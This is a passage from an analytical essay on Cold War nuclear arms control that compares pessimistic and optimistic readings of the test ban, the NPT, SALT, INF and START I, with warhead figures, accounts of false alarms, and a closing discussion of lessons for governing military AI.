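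Cameron also thinks the treaty was partly aimed at West Germany. Signatories could not test in the atmosphere, which made a first bomb much harder to develop, and the Soviets were especially anxious that West Germany should not have one. American and Soviet officials reached an unwritten understanding that West Germany would remain non-nuclear and the Soviets would leave West Berlin alone. The superpowers gave up less. McNamara told the Senate that the treaty might even widen the American lead, because the United States was better at testing underground, and 54 percent of all American tests between 1945 and 1980 took place after 1963. France and China, which both wanted to keep developing their own weapons, did not sign, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

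The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had already tested nuclear weapons, to keep them. All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they were not diverting civilian nuclear material to make them. The treaty did not limit the size of the five countries' arsenals or require them to accept the same inspections.

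The others received vague promises in return. Article VI commits every member to pursue negotiations on "effective measures relating to" disarmament, but it sets no deadline and does not require anyone to conclude them. Cameron cites research by Matthew Harries, who argues that this wording helped governments present the treaty at home as a policy for peace rather than an acceptance of second-class status. The promise of civilian technology was also weaker than it looked, because members could go on working with countries outside the treaty, and the United States was reluctant to cut off help to important holdouts such as Brazil. The most solid benefit for a country without the bomb was probably that its neighbours would not get it either.

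Before offering this bargain to others, the superpowers had to settle what it meant for Germany. Since the 1950s the United States had kept nuclear weapons in NATO allies' territory, under American control but available to allied forces in a war. In the early 1960s it also proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, including West Germany. The Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in 1941, said it would not accept a non-proliferation treaty if such a fleet were created.

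China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made settling the dispute more urgent. That autumn President Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee under the former defence official Roswell Gilpatric, which advised him to put strong pressure on other countries, including allies such as West Germany, to join a treaty. Johnson had inherited the plan for the fleet from Kennedy and later explained that he had supported it because he thought Kennedy and Congress wanted it. Kennedy had already concluded that he would rather be rid of it. NATO replaced the plan with a Nuclear Planning Group, where allied defence ministers could discuss nuclear strategy without owning any of the weapons.

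The plan for a multinational fleet was quietly abandoned in 1966. In return, the Soviets accepted the American weapons already in Europe, and negotiators worded the treaty so that it did not mention them. McDonnell argues that this deal worked because neither side lost anything that mattered militarily and neither could cheat undetected, since nobody could hide such a fleet. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign the treaty, France and China stayed out for decades, and West Germany itself did not ratify it until 1975.

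### Ceilings, 1972–1979

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were the first to deal with the superpowers' long-range forces. The Soviet Union was rapidly building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which fly from one superpower's territory to the other's, and it overtook the United States in the number it had. The talks began in 1969, and in May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow.

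The Interim Agreement froze launchers for five years. According to the official summary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers and was building no more. The Soviet Union had about 1,618, including some unfinished ones that it could complete. Either side could add submarine tubes only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers, so the United States could go from 656 tubes to 710 if it gave up 54 old ICBM launchers. The frozen totals for land and sea combined were 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

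The Americans could accept the smaller number because the agreement left out much of what they were good at. It did not cover bombers or limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 MIRV warheads when the freeze ran out in 1977. Both sides could also modernise and replace their missiles.

Some gaps remained because the two sides could not agree. The United States was worried about very large Soviet missiles, and the agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. But the delegations could not agree on what "heavy" meant, so the Americans announced their own definition on the day of the signing. Six days earlier they had withdrawn a proposed ban on mobile ICBMs, which are hard to count because they move, and declared that they would regard any deployment as inconsistent with the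 agreement's objectives. These two statements warned the Soviets but did not bind them.

Each side used its own satellites and other sensors to check that the other was observing the freeze. Both promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately conceal anything from them, though neither had to change its existing construction practices. A Standing Consultative Commission, staffed by both governments, dealt with questions about compliance.

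The other agreement, the ABM Treaty, had no end date and was much more detailed. It allowed each country to defend its capital and one field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, which reproduces the official text and commentary, explains the further rules that kept these two sites from growing into a national defence. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. New early-warning radars had to be on the country's edge and face outward, so that they could not guide interceptors defending the interior. Neither side could upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down ballistic missiles, or develop interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. The rules also banned interceptors with several independently guided warheads,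 which the Interim Agreement allowed on offensive missiles. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*.

According to the talk published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the two sides agreed to the treaty because the American defence system was expensive and would not have worked, and because the Soviets were glad to avoid a technological race that they expected to lose. The talk overstates the Senate's opposition when it says that the Senate was refusing to pay for the system. Cameron notes that the Senate approved the money in August 1969, by one vote. The narrow margin still showed Nixon how hard it would be to fund new weapons while the country was turning against the Vietnam War. By late 1970 he badly needed a diplomatic success. In May 1971 the two governments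 agreed to pair a treaty on defences, which mattered most to the Soviets, with some limits on offensive missiles, which mattered most to the Americans.

The next round of talks aimed at equal numbers. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed to limit each side to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be MIRV systems. Turning that outline into a treaty took more than four years. The main obstacles were cruise missiles (small pilotless aircraft that fly low to avoid radar) and the Soviet Backfire bomber, which the Americans wanted to count as a long-range weapon. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter's administration proposed much deeper cuts, and the Soviets rejected them as a departure from the Vladivostok agreement.

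SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, set nested limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' official account of the talks. The overall limit of 2,400 would have dropped to 2,250 in 1981. Within it, each side could have up to 1,320 MIRVed missile launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. No more than 1,200 of those could be missile launchers, of which no more than 820 could be for ICBMs.

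Satellite images could not show how many warheads sat under a missile's nose cone, so the negotiators agreed that once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them. They also agreed not to encrypt the radio signals from test flights if doing so would hide a violation, and they banned a Soviet ICBM, the SS-16, because it looked too much like a shorter-range missile that the treaty did not cover.

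SALT II did limit warheads, but it allowed up to ten on each new ICBM and 14 on each submarine missile. A side that put ten warheads on each of the 820 multiple-warhead ICBMs it was allowed would have had 8,200 warheads on land alone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's speaker says the Soviet Union could have added 1,200 weapons without breaking the treaty. A separate protocol would have limited mobile ICBMs and some cruise missiles, but only until the end of 1981. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the treaty never came into force. Both governments nevertheless said they would keep to its terms, and the United States did not renounce them until May 1986.

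### Reykjavik and the first reductions, 1986–1991

President Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II and insisted that any new treaty make real cuts. He also detested nuclear weapons, though few people had guessed this from the arms buildup of his first term. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, thought military spending was ruining the Soviet economy and began offering one arms proposal after another. They met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, and within two days they were discussing the elimination of all nuclear weapons.

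Accounts differ on how far Reagan and Gorbachev got. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's speaker says that they agreed on abolition before the talks collapsed, while McDonnell says only that they came close to agreeing in principle to abolition within ten years. Both say the meeting ended without a deal. The obstacle was Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield that would make missiles useless. Gorbachev wanted to confine the research to laboratories, and Reagan refused. Reagan saw the shield as insurance against cheating after abolition, but the Soviets saw it as a threat during the years of reduction, because a defence that could not stop thousands of warheads might stop the few that were left.

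Even without that quarrel, the plan would have faced the old difficulties. Nobody had found a way to account for the nuclear material both countries had made since the 1940s. Several European governments were relieved when the talks failed, because they still counted on American nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet army.

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were based. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* shows that SALT II counted land-based missiles as ICBMs only above 5,500 kilometres, so the new treaty covered missiles that the earlier ceilings had missed. It did not affect missiles on ships or aircraft, or the long-range forces. The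 Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection, which ended in 2001, ten years after the last of the missiles had gone.

Gottemoeller credits the treaty largely to NATO's 1979 decision to deploy American missiles in Europe in response to new Soviet SS-20s, while offering to negotiate. The American missiles could hit command centres in Moscow almost without warning, which gave the Soviets a reason to trade theirs away. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's speaker credits Gorbachev instead. The timing suggests that both were necessary. The Soviets broke off the talks in 1983 and, as Sokov recounts, did not decide to resume them until 1985, so pressure alone did not produce a deal. But without NATO's deployment, Gorbachev could not have traded Soviet missiles for the removal of American ones.

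START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty that Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed in July 1991, finally cut the long-range forces. Gottemoeller, who worked on it as a junior State Department official, says it reduced deployed warheads from about 12,000 to 6,000 on each side. These figures depended on a counting rule similar to SALT II's. Each missile counted as carrying the most warheads its owner had tested it with, so every Soviet SS-18 counted as ten. Inspectors visited bases, and the two sides exchanged the radio signals from missile tests and data on their forces.

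Work on START had begun in 1982, and the negotiators could build on definitions and counting rules from SALT. Sokov says they more than once rejected a proposal because the side proposing it had misunderstood the other's worry, then talked it through and found a version both could accept. They also had a stronger motive than their predecessors. As Gottemoeller explains, both sides had learned from MIRVs that a cap on launchers could not stop a rival from adding warheads, so each wanted reductions that would prevent the other from racing ahead.

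START I required both countries to eliminate missiles and launchers, but not to dismantle the warheads. Warheads in storage and short-range nuclear weapons did not count toward its limits. The negotiators had secured deep cuts, but they had not solved the problem of accounting for everything each country had made, which the Americans had raised in 1955.

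## The pessimistic reading: the treaties followed the arms race and did not stop it

The superpowers agreed to deep cuts in their long-range weapons only in START I, when their rivalry was almost over. The Soviet Union dissolved within five months of signing it. Pessimists think the timing was no accident. Conservatives among them hold that a treaty with a hostile government cannot make a country safer and may make it weaker. Supporters of disarmament complain that the treaties required too little of both governments. Both groups point out that warheads multiplied during the negotiations.

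### Gray's paradox

The British-born strategist Colin Gray made the conservative case in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), concluding that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant" (quoted in Payne 2020, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*). Gray reasoned that governments arm because they have a political quarrel. The worse the quarrel, the more they need limits on their weapons, but the less willing they are to give up anything that might help them win. Once the quarrel is settled, they have little reason to keep the weapons and can cut them without a treaty. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, gives the example of Britain and France, two nuclear powers with which the United States neither wants nor needs an agreement.

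Political events repeatedly determined when the superpowers could negotiate. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's speaker gives three examples. Eisenhower lost his chance of a test ban in 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and his summit with Khrushchev collapsed. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed the first SALT talks, and the invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II. Payne cites a similar judgement by Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, that relations between the two governments shaped arms control far more than it shaped them.

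Gray's paradox is less convincing as a law because it leaves out rivals who are hostile but still want some of the same things, the case Schelling and Halperin had in mind. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on a test ban less than a year after the Cuban crisis, when their countries were still enemies. Gray could answer that the test ban was unimportant, but he would have to show that from its effects, because if the existence of an agreement is enough to prove that nobody needed it, no treaty could count against his theory.

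*The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, an American Academy of Arts and Sciences article, argues that restraint in weapons can also help to create or reinforce better political relations. A Foreign Policy Research Institute speaker concedes that real arms control seemed to become possible "only when it was no longer necessary", but argues that START still locked in the reductions and inspections while Soviet power was declining. A treaty can be useful even when both sides would have made the cuts anyway, because a later government may want more weapons.

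### How the freeze of 1972 left room for more warheads

SALT I froze the number of launchers at roughly what each side had or was already building. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that the Soviet limit on land-based missiles was 91 more than the Soviet Union then had. The United States had not added a launcher since 1967, so the freeze did not stop any American programme. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), apparently written to brief American officials, presents this as a selling point. It says the United States was "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own programs", and lists MIRVs first among the American programmes that the agreement did not affect.

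The American land-based force shows how this worked. It had 1,054 launchers both before and after the freeze. By the end of 1975, 550 of them held Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, a total of 1,650. Another 440 Minuteman IIs and 54 Titans had one warhead each, and the last ten missiles carried radio transmitters for sending launch orders in a war instead of warheads. The force therefore had 2,144 warheads, compared with 1,044 when each armed missile carried one.

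The Soviet Union started later but went further because its missiles were bigger. The SS-18 carried up to eight warheads in one version and ten in another (Norris and Cochran, 1997, *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*). The table uses earlier year-end estimates from *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, which Norris, Arkin and Cochran compiled for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

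| | US, 1972 | US, 1980 | USSR, 1972 | USSR, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,547 | 1,398 |
| Warheads on land-based missiles | 1,644 | 2,144 | 1,547 | 5,002 |
| Warheads on submarine missiles | 2,384 | 4,896 | 458 | 1,910 |
| All long-range weapons, including bombs on aircraft | 7,601 | 10,608 | 2,573 | 7,480 |

The Soviet Union therefore more than tripled its land-based warheads while reducing its land-based launchers. The exact totals are uncertain. A 1990 edition by Norris and Cochran raises the American figure for 1972 to 7,873, and the Soviet figures assume that every missile carried as many warheads as it could. The Pentagon's public estimates were lower, with American weapons rising from 5,700 in mid-1972 to 9,000 at the start of 1981 and Soviet weapons from 2,500 to 7,000. In every series, though, the American force grew by more than a third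 and the Soviet force nearly tripled.

In mid-1969 Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, warned Nixon's National Security Council that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) shows that a ban on MIRV flight tests was an option. Satellites or radar could have monitored it, and without tests neither side could have relied on the weapon. But the ban had to come soon, because the Americans had begun testing in August 1968, and once a missile had passed its tests, only an on-site inspector could tell how many warheads it carried.

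In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose a moratorium on MIRV tests. Kissinger advised against it because it would limit the president's options, and Nixon chose to keep testing. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs too. He was right about the total, but figures compiled by Norris and colleagues show that the Soviet Union passed the United States in land-based warheads by the end of 1977, the year the freeze expired. Those were the warheads most threatening to American silos.

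Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs because they thought American technology was ahead, and a government will usually be most reluctant to ban a weapon in which it has the lead. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's speaker says that neither side gave up "a single weapon system that it really wanted". Optimists can fairly reply that Kieninger's evidence shows a bad decision rather than a limit on what arms control can do, but the pessimists' case rests on this pattern more than on any one mistake.

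The other reply is that the treaty should be compared with what would have happened without it. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* puts Soviet deployment at some 200 land-based missiles a year during the talks. Five more years at that rate would have added about a thousand launchers, each of which might later have carried several warheads. But the buildup was already slowing. Norris and colleagues count 308 new Soviet launchers in 1970, 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972. It is hard to know whether Soviet planners had nearly finished the buildup or were holding back because they expected a treaty.

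Pessimists also tend to claim both that SALT I merely ratified existing plans and that it pushed the competition into warheads. These claims conflict, because if both governments would have built the same weapons anyway, the treaty diverted nothing. For the United States, the first claim fits better, since its missile warheads had already more than doubled between 1970 and 1972. The politics of ratification provide some evidence for the second, because the Foreign Policy Research Institute's speaker says that both SALT agreements came in exchange for a significant increase in the American defence budget.

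### The restatement of August 2026 and the Krasnoyarsk radar

Gray's argument still has defenders at the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute in Virginia that favours stronger American nuclear forces. Dodge (2026) gives the fullest recent version in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, which has a foreword by Payne. Dodge attributes a century of disappointing agreements to five mistaken American beliefs: that trade makes rivals peaceful, that negotiating improves relations, that rivals build weapons mainly in response to American ones, that rivals think as Americans do, and that they will keep their promises.

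Dodge's main evidence on the third belief is that the Soviet missile force grew faster after the ABM Treaty. McNamara's case against missile defences had led many people to expect that Soviet planners would build fewer missiles once a treaty banned such defences. Dodge cites Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet general who worked on arms control, for the view that the American push for the treaty was a "pleasant surprise" because it freed money for long-range missiles.

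This is a real problem for the view that the Soviet Union only reacted to American moves. But the warhead counts do not support Dodge's claim that Soviet forces grew "even as the United States stopped its nuclear buildup". Between the end of 1972 and the end of 1980 the United States added about 3,000 missile warheads, most of them on submarines. It showed restraint in missile defence and in the size and accuracy of its land-based missiles. The new American warheads gave Soviet planners a reason to build more of their own, with or without a treaty, so the episode does not show how they would have responded to an American halt.

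The Krasnoyarsk radar is relevant to the fifth belief, about compliance. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each side's territory. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large one deep in Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration declared it a violation in 1985, but the Soviet government did not admit this until 1989.

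Dodge concludes from this that detecting a violation achieves little unless the violator faces consequences, and that democracies are slow to act because their leaders do not want to discredit agreements they have claimed credit for. Dodge's older example is the German battleship *Bismarck*, which Germany declared at 35,000 tons but which displaced 41,700. The British Admiralty, one of whose planners had helped to negotiate the naval treaty, was reluctant to believe the real figure even after sinking the ship.

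The second lesson fits the Admiralty better than it fits Reagan. His administration had not negotiated the ABM Treaty and wanted to build missile defences, so it had no obvious motive to protect the treaty's reputation. Reagan also gave Soviet violations as a reason for abandoning the SALT II limits in 1986, so they did not go unanswered. The Soviet Union never finished the radar, so it gained no military benefit from years of expensive construction.

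Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, goes further in *Arms Control* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CSBA. He argues that the Soviet Union had to resolve violations such as the Krasnoyarsk radar before it could get the agreements of the late Cold War. This may be true of START I, but the superpowers signed the INF Treaty in 1987, two years before the Soviet Union admitted the violation. Dodge credits the admission to political change in Moscow rather than to American pressure, and the dates support that explanation. The ABM Treaty therefore seems to have given the Americans a clear standard for judging the radar, but little power to get rid of it.

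Dodge concludes that the United States would probably be more secure without the kind of treaties it has usually signed, and wants a "red team" of sceptics to advise every future negotiation. This claim differs from Gray's. If the ABM Treaty held back American defences for thirty years, as Dodge complains, then arms control was neither impossible nor unimportant. It restrained at least one superpower a good deal, and the dispute is over whether the other gave enough in return.

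### Did the treaties make large arsenals respectable?

Supporters of disarmament were also pessimistic about the treaties. Alva Myrdal, who had represented Sweden at the disarmament talks in Geneva, argued in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) that neither superpower had seriously tried to disarm. In her view, they competed with each other but shared an interest in staying far ahead of everyone else, and their partial agreements gave the public an impression of progress. India similarly complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty bound the countries without nuclear weapons much more tightly than the five that had them.

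On this view, a limit on weapons also legitimizes every weapon up to that limit. Once two governments have signed a treaty allowing each of them 2,400 launchers and bombers, a minister can defend the 2,400th as part of an agreed balance, and a critic who wants none looks unrealistic. The treaties may also have made people less inclined to protest. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's speaker says that talks between the superpowers reassured the public, which he counts as a modest achievement, and that anxiety rose whenever the talks stopped. Someone who thinks the public ought to have been alarmed would see that reassurance as a fault of the talks.

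The timing weakens this critique, because the United States had built tens of thousands of warheads before any treaty limited their number. Governments evidently did not need arms control to feel comfortable with enormous arsenals. The treaties did not end protest either. In the early 1980s, half a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, which went well beyond anything in SALT II. The critics are more persuasive about the treaties' limited ambition. Negotiators who spent seven years on a ceiling were not working on abolition, although their counting rules later helped make reductions possible.

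### The argument from luck

The superpowers avoided nuclear war, which mattered most, but pessimists say this may have been luck. McNamara, defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, said in the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003) that "we lucked out". Two of the best-known false alarms of nuclear attack came later, after the SALT agreements.

On 9 November 1979, data from a test exercise got into the live computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. Screens showed a large Soviet missile attack, and fighters took off. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more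 than five missiles and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflected off clouds.

The absence of nuclear war over four decades is weak evidence of how dangerous those decades were. If the chance of war had been 1 percent a year, the world would still have had about a 67 percent chance of avoiding war for forty years. At 2 percent a year, that chance would have been about 45 percent. The outcome therefore cannot prove that either the treaties or deterrence worked, which weakens the argument of those conservatives who credit the weapons with keeping the peace.

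A false alarm that people catch, however, is partly evidence of safety. In 1979 the officers had independent sensors to check, and in 1983 Petrov had good reasons for his doubts. Petrov also would not have decided whether to retaliate, and much of the story depends on his own recollection. Neither case shows how close the world came to war, but both show what the treaties had left alone. None of the SALT limits restricted how many missiles could be kept ready to fire within minutes, and Norris and Cochran estimate that the United States had about 7,250 long-range weapons on alert at the end of 1989, over 2,100 more than in 1981.

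## The optimistic reading: limited agreements prevented a worse outcome

Optimists accept most of the pessimists' figures and agree that warheads multiplied after 1972 while thousands of weapons stayed ready to fire. But they compare this record with what an unrestrained rivalry would have produced, not with disarmament. In 1969 McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, urged the superpowers "to cap the volcano", a smaller ambition than disarmament. Optimists think this was the right ambition for two governments that were going to remain enemies, and that the treaties largely achieved it.

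*Nuclear Perils in a New Era* (Miller and Arbatov, 2021) makes this case in two essays, one by an American and one by a Russian. Steven Miller treats 1945 to 1970 as an example of a period without arms control. In those years the US military acquired nuclear artillery shells, nuclear land mines and the Davy Crockett, a recoilless rifle, operated by a crew of three, that fired a 51-pound nuclear warhead. Alexey Arbatov describes the first American plan to coordinate all US nuclear forces in a war. It called for 1,850 bombers to drop 4,700 bombs on the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and the Pentagon expected 800 million casualties.

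Miller attributes the buildup to several pressures that reinforced one another. Each government wanted spare weapons in case a surprise attack destroyed much of its arsenal. Each also aimed at the other's weapons, so a new missile on one side gave the other a new target and a reason to build another missile. Neither knew what its rival would have in ten years, when the weapons it was ordering would enter service. American politicians also feared looking weaker, even when the difference in numbers meant little militarily. Missile defences were a further pressure, the one the ABM Treaty addressed.

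### How a cap on defences removed a reason to build missiles

Suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, with one warhead per missile. Each expects a surprise attack to destroy half its missiles, and each thinks it can deter such an attack by threatening to land 40 warheads in return. Without defences 50 would land, so neither needs to build more. Now suppose each side builds 50 interceptors, and each interceptor can stop one warhead. None of the 50 surviving warheads would get through. To land 40, a side now needs 90 survivors and therefore 180 missiles. If both sides build that many, they will have added 100 interceptors and 160 missiles between them, and neither will be safer than before.

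Uncertainty about the rival's future defenses makes the problem worse. A planner who fears that the rival will have 100 interceptors in ten years needs 280 missiles, and may order them even if the rival ends up building only 50 interceptors. If a treaty caps each side at five interceptors, 45 of the 50 surviving warheads get through and the original 100 missiles are still enough. Because the cap also applies to future years, planners don't have to guess how many interceptors the rival will build.

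Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. If each side has 100 missiles and 50 interceptors, a full attack would overwhelm the defence. But if a surprise attack destroyed half of one side's missiles, the attacker's interceptors might stop the remaining 50. Both sides would then have a reason to strike first, since doing so might let them escape retaliation.

Perkovich's *No Losers* quotes a secret letter of January 1967 in which Johnson put McNamara's case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Johnson wrote that Congress and the public were pressing him to build defences and to add forces that could penetrate Soviet defences, and he warned of "colossal costs" on both sides if he gave in.

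The treaty kept defences small. The United States gave up its one permitted site in 1975, though research continued. But both sides kept adding warheads, contrary to what the example would suggest. The American MIRV programme is the hardest case for optimists to explain. McNamara's staff had justified it partly as an answer to Soviet defences, yet it went ahead after the treaty had restricted them. Optimists can reply that the other pressures remained, and that nationwide defences would have led to even more warheads. This is plausible, but it means that the treaty removed only one of several motives for adding warheads. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a study of the scientists who argued against missile defences, Rani thinks that the issue turned out to be somewhat peripheral to slowing the arms race.

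### Replacing guesses with numbers

After Sputnik, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and early in his term Kennedy decided to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. George Rathjens, an American defence scientist whom Miller quotes, wrote in 1969 that each side's reaction to the other was "often premature and/or exaggerated".

Limits and inspections were supposed to give planners real figures on a rival's weapons. Satellites provided some of this information without any treaty, and in 1961 satellite photographs showed that the supposed missile gap was false. But photographs show only what a rival has already built. A treaty ceiling also gives some indication of what the rival will have later, which matters more to someone ordering a missile that will take years to arrive.

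In the 1970s these benefits were modest. The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, so American planners could be fairly sure how many silos the Soviets had and still fear what the Soviets would put in them. The INF Treaty and START I introduced inspections and detailed data exchanges, but by then the rivalry was already easing. Miller thinks missile numbers might still have grown further without the treaties, which is more plausible for the Soviet Union than for the United States.

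### How American ideas reached Moscow

Optimists also value the talks for their own sake. The historian Matthew Ambrose, whom Miller quotes, found that negotiations became so routine that officials saw their task as maintaining the "SALT process" more than reaching the next agreement. Arbatov thinks such a process is useful even when relations improve, because two countries can stop being enemies long before they become allies. This is a good answer to Gray, who left little room for anything between enemies and allies.

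The talks could manage the rivalry only if both sides had some common idea of what made it dangerous. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces that idea to a small group of American experts. He calls them an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want adopted. Such a group could have unusual influence over nuclear strategy because nobody had ever fought a war between two nuclear powers. Generals had no more experience of one than economists did, so political leaders had to rely on theory.

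The group contained several factions. At RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles. Schelling used game theory to explain how two sides that both wanted peace might still attack each other. Scientists from the wartime weapons laboratories advised Eisenhower. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, had directed the staff of a secret government study of American defences in 1957, which convinced him that nothing could really protect the population in a nuclear war. The 1960 issue of *Daedalus* brought many of these people together, and a 20,000-copy printing of the book version sold out.

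Adler compares what happened next to evolution. The experts produced the ideas, and the American government selected them as the basis for negotiations. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and were written into the ABM Treaty. They had first met resistance in the United States, where most senior officers found the theory odd, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes. The theory held that a country with vulnerable missiles is quicker to fire them, which seemed to imply that the United States should not aim at Soviet missiles, and perhaps should not defend its own cities even if it could.

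The Pugwash Conferences, which had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957, were one way for American arguments to reach Moscow. Smaller meetings grew out of them, including a Soviet-American study group that ran for ten years from 1965. At a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964, two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, contributed a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Rani, drawing largely on research by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, reports that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American case that month but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. By 1967 a leading Soviet scientist was arguing for limits at a conference while a Soviet military official argued against them.

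Soviet participants confirmed some of this. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* reports that Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist who led the Soviet group in its early days, said in 1972 that negotiators had used proposals discussed at Pugwash in several treaties, including the ABM Treaty. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a later letter in which a group of Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had helped persuade senior Soviet colleagues that missile defences were futile and would stimulate an arms race. But people who attend such meetings have an interest in remembering them as important, and there is very little direct evidence of what the scientists told Soviet leaders.

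Those leaders had other reasons to sign. Adler's list includes the American lead in technology, the wish to be recognised as an equal and the hope of saving money. They may also have decided that missile defences would not work, in which case they could give them up without losing much and without accepting any theory of stability. Rani considers this about as likely as the alternative, in which Soviet leaders still had hopes for the technology and the scientists' arguments were decisive. Soviet officials did use the American arguments in public and in private, but they may have done so because it was an easy way to talk to Americans. There is therefore better evidence for where the ideas came from than for whether they changed Soviet policy.

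### Norms, the nuclear taboo and accidents

A norm can restrain governments by making weapons harder or riskier to acquire or use. Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country that built a bomb broke no general promise, but a member that builds one now violates a treaty that nearly every state has joined and has to hide the work from inspectors. Governments have also strengthened these restraints after failures. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries began to coordinate their export controls, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to wider powers for international inspectors. In 1960, American officials feared that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers within fifteen years. Miller says the puzzle now is why there are so few.

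The norm against using nuclear weapons, often called the nuclear taboo, is the belief that using them would be wrong in itself, even for a country that would gain militarily. In 1969 testimony to Congress, quoted by Adler, Schelling described a similar "tradition of non-use" that grew stronger every year because people's expectations were partly self-confirming. The longer governments go without using the bomb, the more everyone expects them not to, and the greater the shock if one does. Such a tradition requires only shared expectations, while a taboo also requires a sense that the act is wrong. It is hard to tell from the outside which of them is restraining a government.

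The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, even though neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had any. Fear of the Soviet response may explain some of this restraint, but probably not all of it. The treaties cannot have created the norm against using nuclear weapons, because the Korean War ended ten years before the first test ban. At most they strengthened it. Military planning did not always reflect the norm, and in the 1970s the United States kept about 7,300 short-range nuclear weapons in Europe for a war that might have begun with a Soviet invasion.

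The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2019) uses this history to ask whether governments could control military AI, and draws three lessons. Building a norm into institutions can slow the spread of a weapon. An organised community of experts can get arms control started. The third lesson concerns what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents". In a very complicated system whose parts depend closely on one another, small faults can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone can step in, so even careful operators cannot rule accidents out. Maas expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to such accidents, and therefore considers assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate.

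The warning is also a problem for optimists about the Cold War, because limiting launchers doesn't stop a computer from reporting an attack that isn't happening. The people who caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 had independent sensors and a few minutes to think. A person who supervises a much faster system, or sees only what it reports, may have neither. Governments have nevertheless started with human control. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control nuclear weapons. It takes this as a sign that rivals can still agree on confidence-building measures, the Cold War term for steps that help them avoid a war neither wants. Such an agreement rules out leaving the decision to a machine, but it doesn't ensure that the person who decides will have reliable information.

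### Whose position the treaties protected

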